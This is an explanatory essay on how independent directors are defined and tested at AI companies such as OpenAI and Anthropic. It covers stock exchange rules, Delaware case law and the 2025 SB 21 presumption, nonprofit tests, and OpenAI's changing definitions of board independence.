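# Independent directors on AI company boards: how independence is defined and whether it survives a crisis

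## What a board does at an AI company, and why outsiders sit on it

An independent director sits on a company's board but does not work for the company and, under the applicable rules, has no tie that could compromise their judgment. US stock exchanges expect most listed companies to fill a majority of their board seats with independent directors. Independence matters more than usual at AI developers because OpenAI and Anthropic both present the way they choose directors as a safeguard against carelessly building a dangerous technology for money.

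A director who passes the written test is formally independent. Independence in practice is harder to achieve, because a director must be able and willing to decide against the chief executive, the founders or the investors, and to make the decision last. OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 but could not make the decision last, and he returned within a week.

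### What a board can do

A board of directors is a small group with final authority over a company. Directors choose the chief executive and oversee the executives, who are employees and run the company from day to day. Most directors have another career and give the board only part of their time, but an executive can also be a director. At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, sits on the board and the president, Daniela Amodei, chairs it, according to the company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the paperwork for its sale of shares to the public.

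OpenAI and Anthropic, like most large American companies, are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs what their boards may do. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who do, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. By default, a majority of the directors is a quorum, and a majority of those present decides a vote. On a board of nine, five directors can therefore hold a meeting and three of them can decide a vote, so one or two seats can matter a great deal.

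The board's most important power here is to hire and dismiss the chief executive. *The Delaware Way*, an official state guide to Delaware corporate law, lists this among the board's business decisions, alongside long-term plans and strategy. Founders can sometimes keep this power from the board. At SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which now owns his AI developer xAI, only the holders of a special class of shares can remove Musk as chief executive. Musk controls that class, so the other directors cannot fire him, however independent they are. Fund overseers noted in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026) that "as a mathematical matter" he can lose the job only by voting against himself.

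Boards also approve major transactions, such as mergers. Shareholders vote on some of these too, but the board must still approve them, so directors can block a deal that shareholders want.

Directors also have broader access to company records than shareholders do. Under the Delaware Code, any director may examine the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the job, and if the company refuses, it has to prove that the purpose is improper. A shareholder has to make a sworn demand, describe the purpose in some detail and, in most cases, accept a fixed list of documents. Duane Morris' *Director Access to Corporate Books and Records* reports a 2019 ruling in which Delaware's Court of Chancery, the state's business court, called directors' rights of inspection "virtually unfettered". In practice, directors have to know what to ask for. They may lawfully rely in good faith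 on what the company's officers report to them, and a part-time outsider who wants to know how a model behaved in safety testing will probably hear about it from the people who built the model.

Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act for the benefit of the corporation and its stockholders. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before deciding and to critically read what management gives them. Courts hold directors in breach of this duty only for gross negligence, and a company's charter can exempt them from paying damages for such a breach. The duty of loyalty is stricter. Directors must act in good faith in the company's interest and may not use their seats for their own gain, and no charter can excuse them from liability if they do. They must also make an honest effort to see that the company obeys the law.

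Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a board's decision, even one that turns out badly, if most of the directors have no conflicting interest and they act carefully and in good faith. A board that fires a good chief executive or keeps a bad one therefore has little to fear from a judge, so it matters a great deal who the directors are.

### Why managers should not supervise themselves

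The board sets the chief executive's pay, judges their work and decides when to replace them. If the chief executive's subordinates filled the board, they would be judging the person who decides their own promotions. The usual case for independent directors is that outsiders have less to lose by objecting, though they usually know less about the company too.

Delaware law also gives companies a practical reason to have outside directors. When most of a board has a personal interest in a transaction, the business judgment rule may not apply, and the directors may have to show a court that the deal was entirely fair. Companies can reduce that risk by leaving the decision to disinterested directors, who have no personal stake in it. If disinterested directors are a minority of the board, the statute calls for a committee of at least two of them.

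Tesla, Musk's car company, is the familiar example of how this can go wrong. The Standard's *SpaceX IPO filing shows Elon Musk can retain board control* notes that Tesla classes a majority of its nine directors as independent under Nasdaq's standards, while critics have long thought the board, which includes Musk's brother Kimbal, too close to him. In 2024 a judge cancelled Musk's $56 billion pay package, ruling that the board had lacked independence when it awarded the package in 2018. A ruling in December 2025 restored the pay.

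### People who are neither shareholders nor customers

Anthropic gave a further reason for involving outsiders at AI companies when it announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and were given the power to elect, in time, a majority of its board. Customers, workers and suppliers can negotiate terms that make up for any harm they suffer from dealing with a company. The general public has no contract to negotiate, so people can breathe a factory's smoke, or lose their savings when a bank they don't use fails, without having agreed to any terms. Anthropic thinks AI may cause this kind of harm on an unprecedented scale, up to "fundamental threats to humanity", before laws and social norms have caught up. Only stockholders have the rights to elect, remove and sue directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written for the Harvard Law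 School Forum on Corporate Governance by the lawyers who drafted the trust, describes the founders' thinking in similar terms.

An ordinary independent director does little to protect third parties from a risky AI model. The director's job is to keep managers honest on the shareholders' behalf, and the shareholders may be the ones who most want the model on the market. Protecting third parties requires changing either what directors may take into account or who chooses them.

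The public benefit corporation, a for-profit form that Delaware has allowed since 2013, changes what directors may take into account. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's named benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

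The directors owe no duty to any member of the public on account of that benefit, and only stockholders can sue over the balancing. To sue, they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on November 20, 2026, a price at which $2 million buys about 22,500 shares. Somebody harmed by a model who owns no stock has no claim of this kind. Anthropic acknowledged when it announced the trust that the corporate form permits directors to weigh the public's interests but does not make them answerable to the public.

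The first written ruling on these duties came in July 2026. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation, was running short of cash, and two existing lenders offered money on terms that could raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. A committee of independent, disinterested directors accepted. Other stockholders sued, relying on the rule that directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best price. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) explains that the court instead held directors of a public benefit corporation to the three-way balance, and dismissed the claims because the committee's decision was informed and disinterested. The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee was independent.

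*Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the boards of these corporations should have "significant protection and flexibility". (Simmerman helped design Anthropic's trust.) That flexibility seems to protect directors who hold back a profitable model for safety's sake, and probably also those who release a dangerous one after an informed discussion. Nobody in the MPower case argued that the committee had given the public's interests too little weight, so it is unclear how a court would treat that complaint.

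Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's nonprofit parent are both meant to change who chooses the directors. A nonprofit parent is an organisation without shareholders that controls a business and is bound to a stated mission. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* explains that the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that runs the business, and that both have the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that the Foundation alone appoints the Group's directors and can remove them, and that on questions of safety and security those directors may consider only the mission. Delaware's attorney general also oversees the state's nonprofits and represents their beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

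The same settlement gave OpenAI a board observer, who attends a board's meetings and reads its papers but has no vote. The observer is Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model. He is not allowed to be a director of the Group, but he can attend all its board and committee meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. This means he cannot vote on the Group's board, but he is also free of a Group director's duty to balance stockholders' returns against other interests.

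### Where the boards sit

OpenAI has two boards, one for the Foundation and one for the Group beneath it. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported in October 2025 that they had virtually the same members. Anthropic has one board, and the trust elects most of its members. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, and the shares have traded on Nasdaq since November 2026. Google DeepMind is a unit of Google, so it answers to the board of Google's parent, Alphabet, which has many other things to oversee. Meta also develops AI in-house, under the board of the whole company. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, which makes Meta a controlled company and lets it skip some exchange rules on independent directors, though Multibagg AI, summarising a Reuters report, notes that most of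 its directors are independent anyway. xAI belongs to SpaceX, which agreed to buy it in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). SpaceX sold shares to the public in June. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) put Musk's share of SpaceX's votes at 85.1%, enough to elect the entire board. xAI's place in this structure may change again, since Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger* describes committees at SpaceX and Tesla looking into a closer connection.

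### Independent of whom?

A director is independent of a particular party, which companies seldom name in their announcements. In a hypothetical case, a retired hospital executive joins the board of an AI developer. She has never worked there, first met the founders at her interview, and would readily vote to dismiss the chief executive. But she also owns a large part of a firm that rents the developer its data centres. When the safety staff ask the board to pause a training run for three months, her firm stands to lose a quarter's rent. She is independent of management but not of a supplier. She could recuse herself, which means leaving the discussion and not voting, but a large share of an AI developer's big decisions are about computing, and if she recused herself from all of them, she could do little to supervise the company.

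Founders need to be considered separately from management, because a founder's control of a company may rest more on votes or old loyalties than on a job title. SpaceX appointed the venture capitalist Roelof Botha as an independent director in June 2026 and put him on its audit committee. Gibson (2026), in *Roelof Botha joins SpaceX board*, describes him as a long-time ally of Musk, which can also be true of an independent director.

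Directors appointed by investors pose nearly the opposite problem. A venture fund's appointee may be willing to replace the chief executive but not to give up revenue for the public's sake. Companies often pay directors in shares so that they will think like shareholders, and under Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations, owning shares does not by itself create a conflict of interest when a director balances profit against public benefit. Anthropic's trustees are unusual in having no financial stake.

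In this industry, investors are hard to separate from customers and suppliers. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers it financing to help pay for the equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its stock in November 2026, as Zinner describes. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and has a financing agreement with it, while competing with it through Google DeepMind. SpaceX, which owns another competitor, xAI, has a contract to sell Anthropic computing power for $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic has a class of non-voting shares, held mainly by strategic business partners, which limits their power in elections, but a supplier of scarce computing power hardly needs a vote to influence the company. Executives can also sit on a rival's board. Donald Harrison, an Alphabet executive, was a SpaceX director from 2015 until 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's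 *SpaceX Board Member Donald Harrison Resigns After 11 Years* (2026), and SpaceX owned xAI during his last months there.

Government can be both an AI company's regulator and its customer. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, among the Foundation's independent directors. A military career gives a director no reason to go easy on a chief executive. It could matter more if the board had to decide whether to sell a model to the armed forces, though many people would want someone with his experience involved in that decision.

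## The tests that decide whether a director is independent

A company can call a director independent despite many of the ties just described. Stock exchanges, Delaware's courts, the IRS and California all have their own tests, and the same person can pass one and fail another.

### What the stock exchanges require

Nasdaq defines an independent director in its Rule 5605(a)(2), and the New York Stock Exchange does so in section 303A.02 of its Listed Company Manual. Both exchanges list ties that automatically disqualify a director, then leave the board to judge whether anyone who clears the list has some other relationship that matters. The facts mostly come from the directors, who typically fill in a questionnaire each year about their jobs, investments and relatives.

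Under both NYSE and Nasdaq rules, a director is not independent if they work for the company or did so in the last three years, or if a close relative was an executive officer there in that time. The NYSE counts spouses, parents, children, siblings, in-laws and anyone who shares the director's home, apart from domestic staff. Nasdaq also counts siblings, so Kimbal Musk cannot be an independent director of Tesla while his brother runs it. An executive's best friend could be independent, and so could a former spouse under the NYSE's rule, which lets companies ignore people who are no longer relatives because of divorce.

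A director also fails if the company paid them or a close relative more than $120,000 in any twelve months of the last three years. Nasdaq's limit was $100,000 until it proposed the higher figure in 2008, and the SEC (2008), the federal securities regulator, reported that it received no comments on the change. Fees for serving on the board do not count towards the limit, however large they are. Both exchanges also disqualify people with certain recent ties to the company's auditor, and executives of another business if one of the company's own executives sits on that business's pay committee.

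The exchanges differ most over business dealings. Under the NYSE test, a director is not independent if they currently work for another company, or a close relative is an executive officer there, and that company's payments to or from the listed company exceeded a limit in any of the last three fiscal years. The limit is $1 million or 2% of the other company's gross revenue, whichever is greater. Nasdaq's limit is $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is greater. Its test disqualifies the other company's partners, controlling shareholders and executive officers, but not its ordinary employees. It also disqualifies directors whose close relatives hold any of those three positions.

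These details matter when the sums are as large as they are in AI. Suppose a cloud company with revenue of $100 billion sells an AI developer $3 billion of computing in a year, and the cloud company's finance chief sits on the developer's board. The NYSE's limit would be $2 billion, so the finance chief would not be independent. Nasdaq's list would not disqualify the finance chief, because its limit would be $5 billion. If the developer were the seller instead and had revenue of $10 billion, Nasdaq's limit would drop to $500 million and the NYSE's would stay at $2 billion.

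Anthropic's contract for SpaceX's computing power comes to $15 billion for a full year. That is almost certainly more than 5% of SpaceX's revenue, as it would be unless SpaceX took in at least $300 billion. An executive officer of SpaceX therefore could not be an independent director of Anthropic, but an outside director of SpaceX could, because neither exchange's rule on business payments covers someone who only sits on the other company's board.

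The NYSE's list does not disqualify the retired hospital executive in the earlier example, who owns a large part of a data-centre firm, because she does not work for the firm. Nasdaq's rules disqualify her if her stake gives her control of the firm and the rent is above the limit. The NYSE also considers only a director's current employer under this item, so someone who leaves a supplier on Friday can pass on Monday.

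Nasdaq and the NYSE also treat gifts to charities differently. Nasdaq applies its payment limit to a charity that a director runs. The NYSE does not, but a listed company must disclose donations above $1 million or 2% of the charity's revenue if an independent director is an executive officer there. Either rule could apply to an AI developer that funds a university institute or a safety nonprofit.

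Even if a director has none of the listed disqualifying ties, the NYSE requires the board to determine that the director has no "material relationship" with the company, either personally or as a partner, shareholder or officer of another organisation. Nasdaq excludes anyone with a relationship that, in the board's opinion, would interfere with independent judgment. A board could use this step to disqualify a close friend of the chief executive, but the decision falls to the friend's fellow directors, who may owe their own seats to the chief executive.

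Owning shares, even a lot of them, does not by itself stop a director from counting as independent. The NYSE says its concern is independence from management, and a large shareholder may be very critical of the chief executive.

A director who passes these tests counts towards the independent majority that both exchanges require, and can sit on the committees that nominate directors and set executives' pay. Newly listed companies have a year to reach that majority, and controlled companies don't need one.

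### The audit committee

After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress ordered stricter rules for audit committees, which oversee a company's accounts. The SEC's Rule 10A-3, which both exchanges must enforce, bars committee members from taking any consulting, advisory or other fee from the company beyond their pay as directors. The $120,000 allowance therefore does not apply to them, and payments to a member's law firm or bank can also count as prohibited fees.

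Audit committee members also may not be "affiliates", which broadly means people who control the company or are controlled by it. Anyone who holds 10% or less of the voting shares and is not an executive officer is not treated as an affiliate, while a larger holder's status depends on the facts. A venture capitalist whose fund owns 30% of a company might therefore count towards the independent majority but have trouble qualifying for the audit committee.

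The NYSE requires an audit committee to have at least three members, all financially literate and one with accounting or financial management expertise. Neither the NYSE nor Nasdaq requires a comparable committee for safety, so an AI developer that wants one has to write its own rules about who may sit on it.

### How Delaware's courts decide

A stock exchange's independence label covers a director's whole service on a board, while a Delaware judge considers one decision at a time, usually because a stockholder has sued over it. The judge first considers whether each director was disinterested, then whether each was independent, which in court means not being beholden to somebody with a personal stake in the decision. An outside director who votes on her own fees is interested in that vote, even if she is beholden to nobody else.

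Courts often have to consider whether directors are independent before any trial. When executives harm a company, the claim against them belongs to the company, so its board normally decides whether to sue. A stockholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf without first asking the board must allege specific facts showing that asking would be futile because at least half the directors are disqualified. A director is disqualified if they benefited personally, face a substantial likelihood of liability, or lack independence from someone who benefited or faces such liability.

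*In re Oracle* (2003) is the best-known case about non-financial ties. Stockholders accused four insiders at the software company Oracle, including its chief executive, Larry Ellison, of trading on inside information. The board gave two new directors, both Stanford professors, the power to decide whether Oracle should pursue the claims, and the directors recommended dropping them. Both directors had tenure, and neither depended on the defendants for a living. But one defendant was a Stanford professor who had taught one of the directors, another was a major donor to the university, and Ellison had given money there and considered giving much more.

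Vice Chancellor Leo Strine held that the professors had failed to prove their independence. He reasoned that people act out of friendship and collegiality as well as greed, that some follow a moral code, and that a professor would find it hard to accuse a colleague and a benefactor of insider trading. He did not find that either professor had acted in bad faith. The claims still failed the next year for lack of evidence.

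Oracle's committee had to prove its own independence. Friendship usually counts for less when a stockholder has the burden instead. In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), the Delaware Supreme Court would not let a stockholder sue based on Martha Stewart's friendships with directors of her company. The stockholder needed facts suggesting that a director would risk their reputation rather than the relationship, and moving in the same social circle was not enough.

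*Sandys v. Pincus* (2016) gives examples of such facts. The case concerned Zynga, an online games company whose founder, Mark Pincus, had sold shares before the price fell. One director and her husband owned a private plane with Pincus. The Delaware Supreme Court thought this suggested an unusually close friendship, since few people share a plane and doing so takes a good deal of cooperation. Two other directors were partners in a venture capital firm that had invested in Zynga and in a business co-founded by Pincus's wife.

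Zynga had not classified those two partners as independent under Nasdaq's rules, and the majority gave this considerable weight. If a company's own board will not call someone independent, a court has reason to doubt that they are. But the judges did not accept that passing an exchange's test settles the matter in court. One justice dissented and would have upheld the dismissal.

*Tornetta v. Musk* (2024), the ruling that cancelled Musk's pay package at Tesla, concerned the directors' deference to him. As the Delaware Supreme Court's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025) recounts, the trial judge found that Musk had controlled this particular decision, although he held only 21.9% of the votes and the process had some of the usual safeguards. Musk and his brother had recused themselves, six other directors had approved the package unanimously, and stockholders unconnected with the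 Musks had voted 73% in favor. But Musk sped up and slowed down the process as he liked. There was no evidence that the directors had bargained hard with him over the size of the award, and they had not properly compared it with pay at other companies.

The judge, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick, also examined how close the directors were to Musk. Antonio Gracias had gone on holiday with Musk's family. Robyn Denholm had made most of her wealth from her pay as a Tesla director, and later received $280 million from selling some of the options, which she called "life-changing". A stock exchange would not count that money against her independence because it was payment for board service. The stockholders' vote did not save the package, because Tesla had not told them enough about the directors' conflicts.

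When the Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's pay package in December 2025, it awarded the stockholder who had sued $1 in damages. The justices reasoned that cancelling the plan could not put everyone back where they had started, because Musk had worked for six years to meet its targets. They wrote that they had "varying views" on whether Musk and the directors had done wrong, and did not decide the point. Bell, Kristy and Grasso, in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Rescission*, complain that this left many questions open, while Bloomberg Government's *Musk Ruling Mollifies Controllers, Shields Chancery* (2026) emphasises that it left the findings about Musk's control intact. Both descriptions are fair, since a later judge can still use McCormick's reasoning about deference but cannot say that the higher court approved it.

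### Delaware's presumption of 2025

By then Delaware's legislature had made such cases harder to bring. Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), enacted in March 2025, rewrote section 144 of the state's corporate law. If a listed company's board has determined that a director meets the exchange's criteria for independence, and the director is not a party to the disputed deal, a judge must now presume that the director is disinterested. The statute uses "disinterested" for both of the courts' questions, so the term covers ties to other people as well as a personal stake.

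A stockholder can overcome the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" showing that the director has a material interest in the deal, or a material relationship with somebody who does. An interest or relationship is material if it is likely to impair the director's objectivity. The relationship can be of any kind, so a close friendship could qualify.

If a controlling stockholder is on the other side of the deal, the board has to apply the exchange's criteria a second time, treating that stockholder as if it were the company. A director whose firm does a lot of business with the stockholder might pass the first test but fail the second.

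The first ruling on the presumption, *Ayers v. Foley*, came in June 2026. It concerned Fidelity National Financial, whose board had granted its founder and chairman, Bill Foley, about $50 million in stock. The board had classed nine of its 11 directors as independent under NYSE rules. A stockholder objected that directors sat on other boards with Foley, had business connections with him and owned minority stakes in sports teams alongside him. Vice Chancellor Lori Will held that these ties were not enough to rebut the presumption. She read "substantial" to require facts of real significance and, as Bouchard, Darby and colleagues report in *Delaware’s First Read on the DGCL Section 144 Safe Harbor*, "a collection of trivial facts" does not become substantial because there are many of them.

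She also applied the presumption more widely than the company's opponents wanted. Much of section 144 concerns safe harbours, procedures that shield a conflicted deal from lawsuits if disinterested directors or stockholders approve it. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Provides First Interpretation of Recently Amended DGCL Section 144* (2026) explains that the presumption now also applies when a court decides whether a stockholder may sue without first asking the board.

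The exchange had classified the directors as independent, which protected them when they voted on Foley's stock. The presumption did not help them when they voted on their own stock awards, because they were parties to that decision. The judge let the claims over those awards go ahead against the directors who had approved them.

Thomas Rutledge, a stockholder in Clearway Energy, had meanwhile challenged SB 21 itself in a suit over the company's $117 million purchase of assets from its controlling stockholder. According to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*, he argued that the act unlawfully cut back the Court of Chancery's powers and wiped out claims that stockholders already had. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments in February 2026. According to Sidley's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Section 144 Safe Harbor Amendments*, the case concerned the safe harbours and the act's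 retroactive effect. The justices were not asked whether an exchange's test is a good guide to independence.

Much of the case for SB 21 was about keeping companies in Delaware. Musk had responded to the Tornetta ruling by announcing a vote on moving Tesla to Texas. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) calls the act an effort to win back businesses considering leaving. Potter Anderson, the law firm that defended the act for the state, mentions the fees Delaware earns from companies registered there.

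The better argument for the amendments is that they make rulings on independence more predictable. Experienced directors tend to know one another, and under the older case law it was hard to predict whether a judge would count a particular dinner or joint investment against them. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *First Court of Chancery Decision Interpreting New DGCL Amendments Provides Greater Certainty*, the approach in *Ayers* should remove much of that uncertainty. But Delaware's courts had always presumed directors independent to some degree, and after *Beam* the stockholder in *Ayers* might well have lost even without the amendments.

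Neff, Gerber and colleagues note in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Delaware General Corporation Law Section 144 Amendments* that critics called the act contrary to Delaware law. Another objection is practical. The exchanges wrote their lists to identify ties to a company, and the NYSE itself acknowledges that no list can anticipate every conflict. In court, the problem is often a tie to a person, such as a founder who holds too few votes to count as a controlling stockholder. The board never has to apply the second test to such a founder, so its finding that a director is independent of the company also covers ties to the founder. The board also makes that finding about its own members.

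Stockholders now need stronger facts to challenge a director's independence, and they have fewer documents in which to find them because SB 21 also narrowed their access to company records. A shared aeroplane might still be enough, but they would first have to find out about it.

Anthropic's directors now qualify for the presumption because the company is listed. Directors of private companies do not, but section 144 also says, for listed and private companies alike, that being chosen by someone with an interest in a deal is not by itself evidence that a director lacks independence. The statute's definition of a controlling stockholder includes anyone with the right to elect a majority of the board, which on a plain reading covers the OpenAI Foundation. If the Foundation made a deal with OpenAI Group, a stockholder could not disqualify the Group's directors merely by showing that the Foundation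 had appointed them.

### Tests for nonprofits

Nonprofits have no shareholders to bring such suits, and the tests that apply to them are simpler. Most larger tax-exempt organisations in the United States file Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) every year, and have to state how many voting members of their board are independent. Under the form's instructions, a member must meet several conditions for the whole tax year:

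- Neither the nonprofit nor a related organisation paid the member as an officer or employee.
- The member received no more than $10,000 from them as a contractor, leaving aside expenses and reasonable pay for board service.
- Neither the member nor a relative took part in a transaction with the nonprofit that it must report on the form's Schedule L, or in a similar one with a related organisation.

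Schedule L covers loans and grants to insiders as well as business deals. A nonprofit generally reports a deal there if the year's payments exceed $100,000, or if a single transaction exceeds the greater of $10,000 or 1% of the nonprofit's revenue. Deals with a business count if insiders and their families own more than 35% of it.

Where a nonprofit controls a company, the condition about related organisations means that the company's chief executive cannot be an independent member of the nonprofit's board, even if the nonprofit pays them nothing. Someone who only owns shares in the company can still count as independent. Under the instructions, donors can too, no matter how much they gave.

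A nonprofit counts its own independent directors and reports the number on a public form, which journalists and regulators can check. It need only make a reasonable effort to get the facts, for example by sending its directors a questionnaire. Federal tax law sets no minimum number of independent directors, and reporting the number does not remove anyone from the board.

Section 5227 of California's Corporations Code limits "interested persons" to 49% of a nonprofit's board. These are people whom the nonprofit is paying for work done in the previous 12 months, whether as employees or contractors, and their close relatives. Reasonable fees for being a director do not count. A nine-member board could therefore include as many as four employees.

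The limit covers nonprofit public benefit corporations formed under California law, which are mostly charities. It does not cover the for-profit public benefit corporations described earlier, despite their similar name, or religious corporations and mutual benefit corporations such as trade associations. OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware, so section 5227 does not directly bind it.

The state's attorney general, among others, can sue to correct a breach, but a breach does not invalidate anything the board has agreed to. As written, the section covers pay from the nonprofit itself, so a director with a fortune in shares of its for-profit subsidiary would not be an interested person because of those shares.

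California, like the stock exchanges, has stricter rules for audit committees. Charities that have to report to the attorney general and take in $2 million or more a year, not counting government money, must keep staff off the committee. Committee members also may not have a material financial interest in any business that deals with the charity.

### Rivals, friends and fellow believers

None of the written lists mentions competitors. An executive of a rival AI developer could pass Nasdaq's list if the two companies did little business together, though a sensible board would probably disqualify them at the next step. The Clayton Act, a 1914 antitrust law, often bars the same person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations. It is meant to protect competition and does not cover someone who only owns shares in a rival.

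It is even harder to write a rule about shared beliefs. A director who is convinced that only this company can be trusted to build advanced AI may find it as hard to vote for a pause as one who owns its shares. But a company with a mission wants directors who believe in it, and nobody would call a hospital's board compromised because all its members want to cure the sick. A judge could start from Strine's remark about people who live by a creed, though none of the rulings described here was decided on the basis of shared beliefs.

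| Tie | Nasdaq and NYSE | Delaware courts | SB 21 presumption (listed companies) | IRS Form 990 | California's 49% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Caught, for three years | Caught if the job makes the director beholden | No presumption if the director fails the exchange's test | Caught, including jobs at related organisations | Caught if paid for work in the last 12 months |
| Shares | Missed, though a large holder may be barred from the audit committee | Caught if the stake gives the director a personal interest in the decision | Missed unless a stockholder has substantial facts | Missed | Missed |
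| Customer or supplier contracts | Caught above the payment limits, for people in certain positions | Caught if they matter enough to the director | Below the exchange's limits, missed without substantial facts | Caught if reportable on Schedule L | Missed unless the nonprofit pays the director or a relative for work |
| Rival business | Missed by the lists; left to the board | Caught if the decision affects the director's interest in the rival | Missed unless a stockholder has substantial facts | Missed | Missed |
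| Friendship | Missed by the lists; left to the board | Caught if unusually close | Missed unless a stockholder has substantial facts | Missed | Missed |
| Shared ideology | Missed | Missed in the cases above | Missed | Missed | Missed |

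## How OpenAI defines independence, and how its directors measure up

OpenAI is not yet listed on a stock exchange, so it has been free to choose its own test of independence. In 2019 it limited how directors with a financial stake could vote. By 2023 it called directors independent if they owned no equity in OpenAI. Since October 2025 the test has been whether the directors think a colleague's outside ties could compromise that colleague's judgment.

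### The equity rules of 2019 and 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money from investors. The nonprofit's board controlled the new business. OpenAI said that only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the business at one time, and that only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, such as payouts to investors and employees.

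If three of seven directors owned stakes in OpenAI and the board was considering whether to hold back a profitable model, the other four would decide. The rule was close to the Delaware courts' definition of a disinterested director, and it didn't depend on a director's general reputation for independence. But somebody had to decide which votes involved a conflict, and nearly every big decision at an AI developer affects its investors. The rule also covered only stakes in OpenAI, so a director who owned one of its suppliers could vote on everything.

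By 2023 OpenAI's website said that a majority of the board was independent and that independent directors held no equity in the company. The board that dismissed Altman that November had six members. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

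Only three of the six directors were outsiders, so OpenAI's claim of an independent majority could be true only if one of the employees counted as independent. The most likely candidate would be Altman, whose only equity was a small indirect interest through an investment fund. A definition that counts the chief executive as independent is useless for supervising him, and OpenAI probably didn't mean it that way. At the start of 2023 the board had six outsiders and three employees. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd then left, and perhaps nobody updated the claim.

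The equity rule also did not cover D'Angelo's business. Quora runs Poe, an app through which people use chatbots from several developers, including OpenAI. In November 2023 OpenAI began letting its customers build and share customised chatbots, much as Poe did. D'Angelo was therefore running a company that was both a customer and a competitor of the one he supervised, but he counted as independent under the rule because he owned no OpenAI equity.

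OpenAI must apply Form 990's stricter test in its tax filings, and under that test neither Altman nor his two colleagues could have counted as independent in 2023. OpenAI released its form for 2024 in November 2025, according to Fortune (2026). The board had nine members at the end of 2024, including Altman, so OpenAI could properly have reported at most eight as independent. The correct number would be lower if any director's company had done business with OpenAI that the nonprofit had to report on Schedule L. The form gives only the number of independent members, so readers can't tell from it which directors OpenAI counted.

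In May 2025, while California's attorney general was reviewing OpenAI's planned restructuring, the company's lawyers answered a group of nonprofits and labour leaders who wanted the state to intervene. Their letter, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), called the board "majority independent" and listed eight independent directors, everyone on the board except Altman: D'Angelo, Larry Summers, Bret Taylor, Nicole Seligman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Zico Kolter and Adebayo Ogunlesi.

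The lawyers' short biographies left out some of the most relevant facts. They listed Taylor's past jobs at Salesforce, Twitter and Facebook but not Sierra, the AI company he runs now. They identified D'Angelo as Quora's chief executive but did not mention that Quora is an OpenAI customer. The letter also counted five new independent directors who joined in the months after the November 2023 crisis. One of them, Fidji Simo, later left the board to become OpenAI's chief executive of applications. Nothing suggests she sought the job while she was a director, but the tests described so far cover only a director's past and present ties to a company, not a job the director may hope to get.

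### Paragraphs 15 and 16 of the California memorandum

California's attorney general dropped his objections in return for written commitments, which OpenAI signed in October 2025. Paragraph 15 of his *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires a majority of independent directors on the board of OpenAI Group PBC. These directors may not be employees or members of management, or have any relationship or interest that, "in the determination of the PBC Board", could compromise their judgment. Paragraph 16 requires the Group to have three committees of only independent directors: one for audit and risk, one for pay, and one for nominations and governance. It also calls for "robust" governance guidelines and conflict-of-interest policies.

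This definition is demanding in some ways. Nasdaq excludes a director whose relationship, in the board's opinion, *would* interfere with independent judgment, while paragraph 15 excludes one whose relationship *could* compromise it. The word "interest" is broad enough to cover shares in OpenAI, a supplier or a rival. The paragraph's stated purpose is oversight that reinforces "accountability and mission alignment", whereas the NYSE is mainly concerned with independence from management. A director who is willing to fire Altman but whose own company needs OpenAI's next model on time might satisfy the NYSE and still fall short of paragraph 15's purpose.

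The definition's weakness is that OpenAI's board applies it without first having to apply a stock exchange's list of disqualifying relationships, as a listed company's board must. The board could decide that a manager who resigned last week, Altman's brother, or someone whose firm receives half its income from OpenAI is independent. Such a decision is unlikely and might not survive a challenge, but the memorandum contains no waiting period, rule about relatives or payment limit to prevent it.

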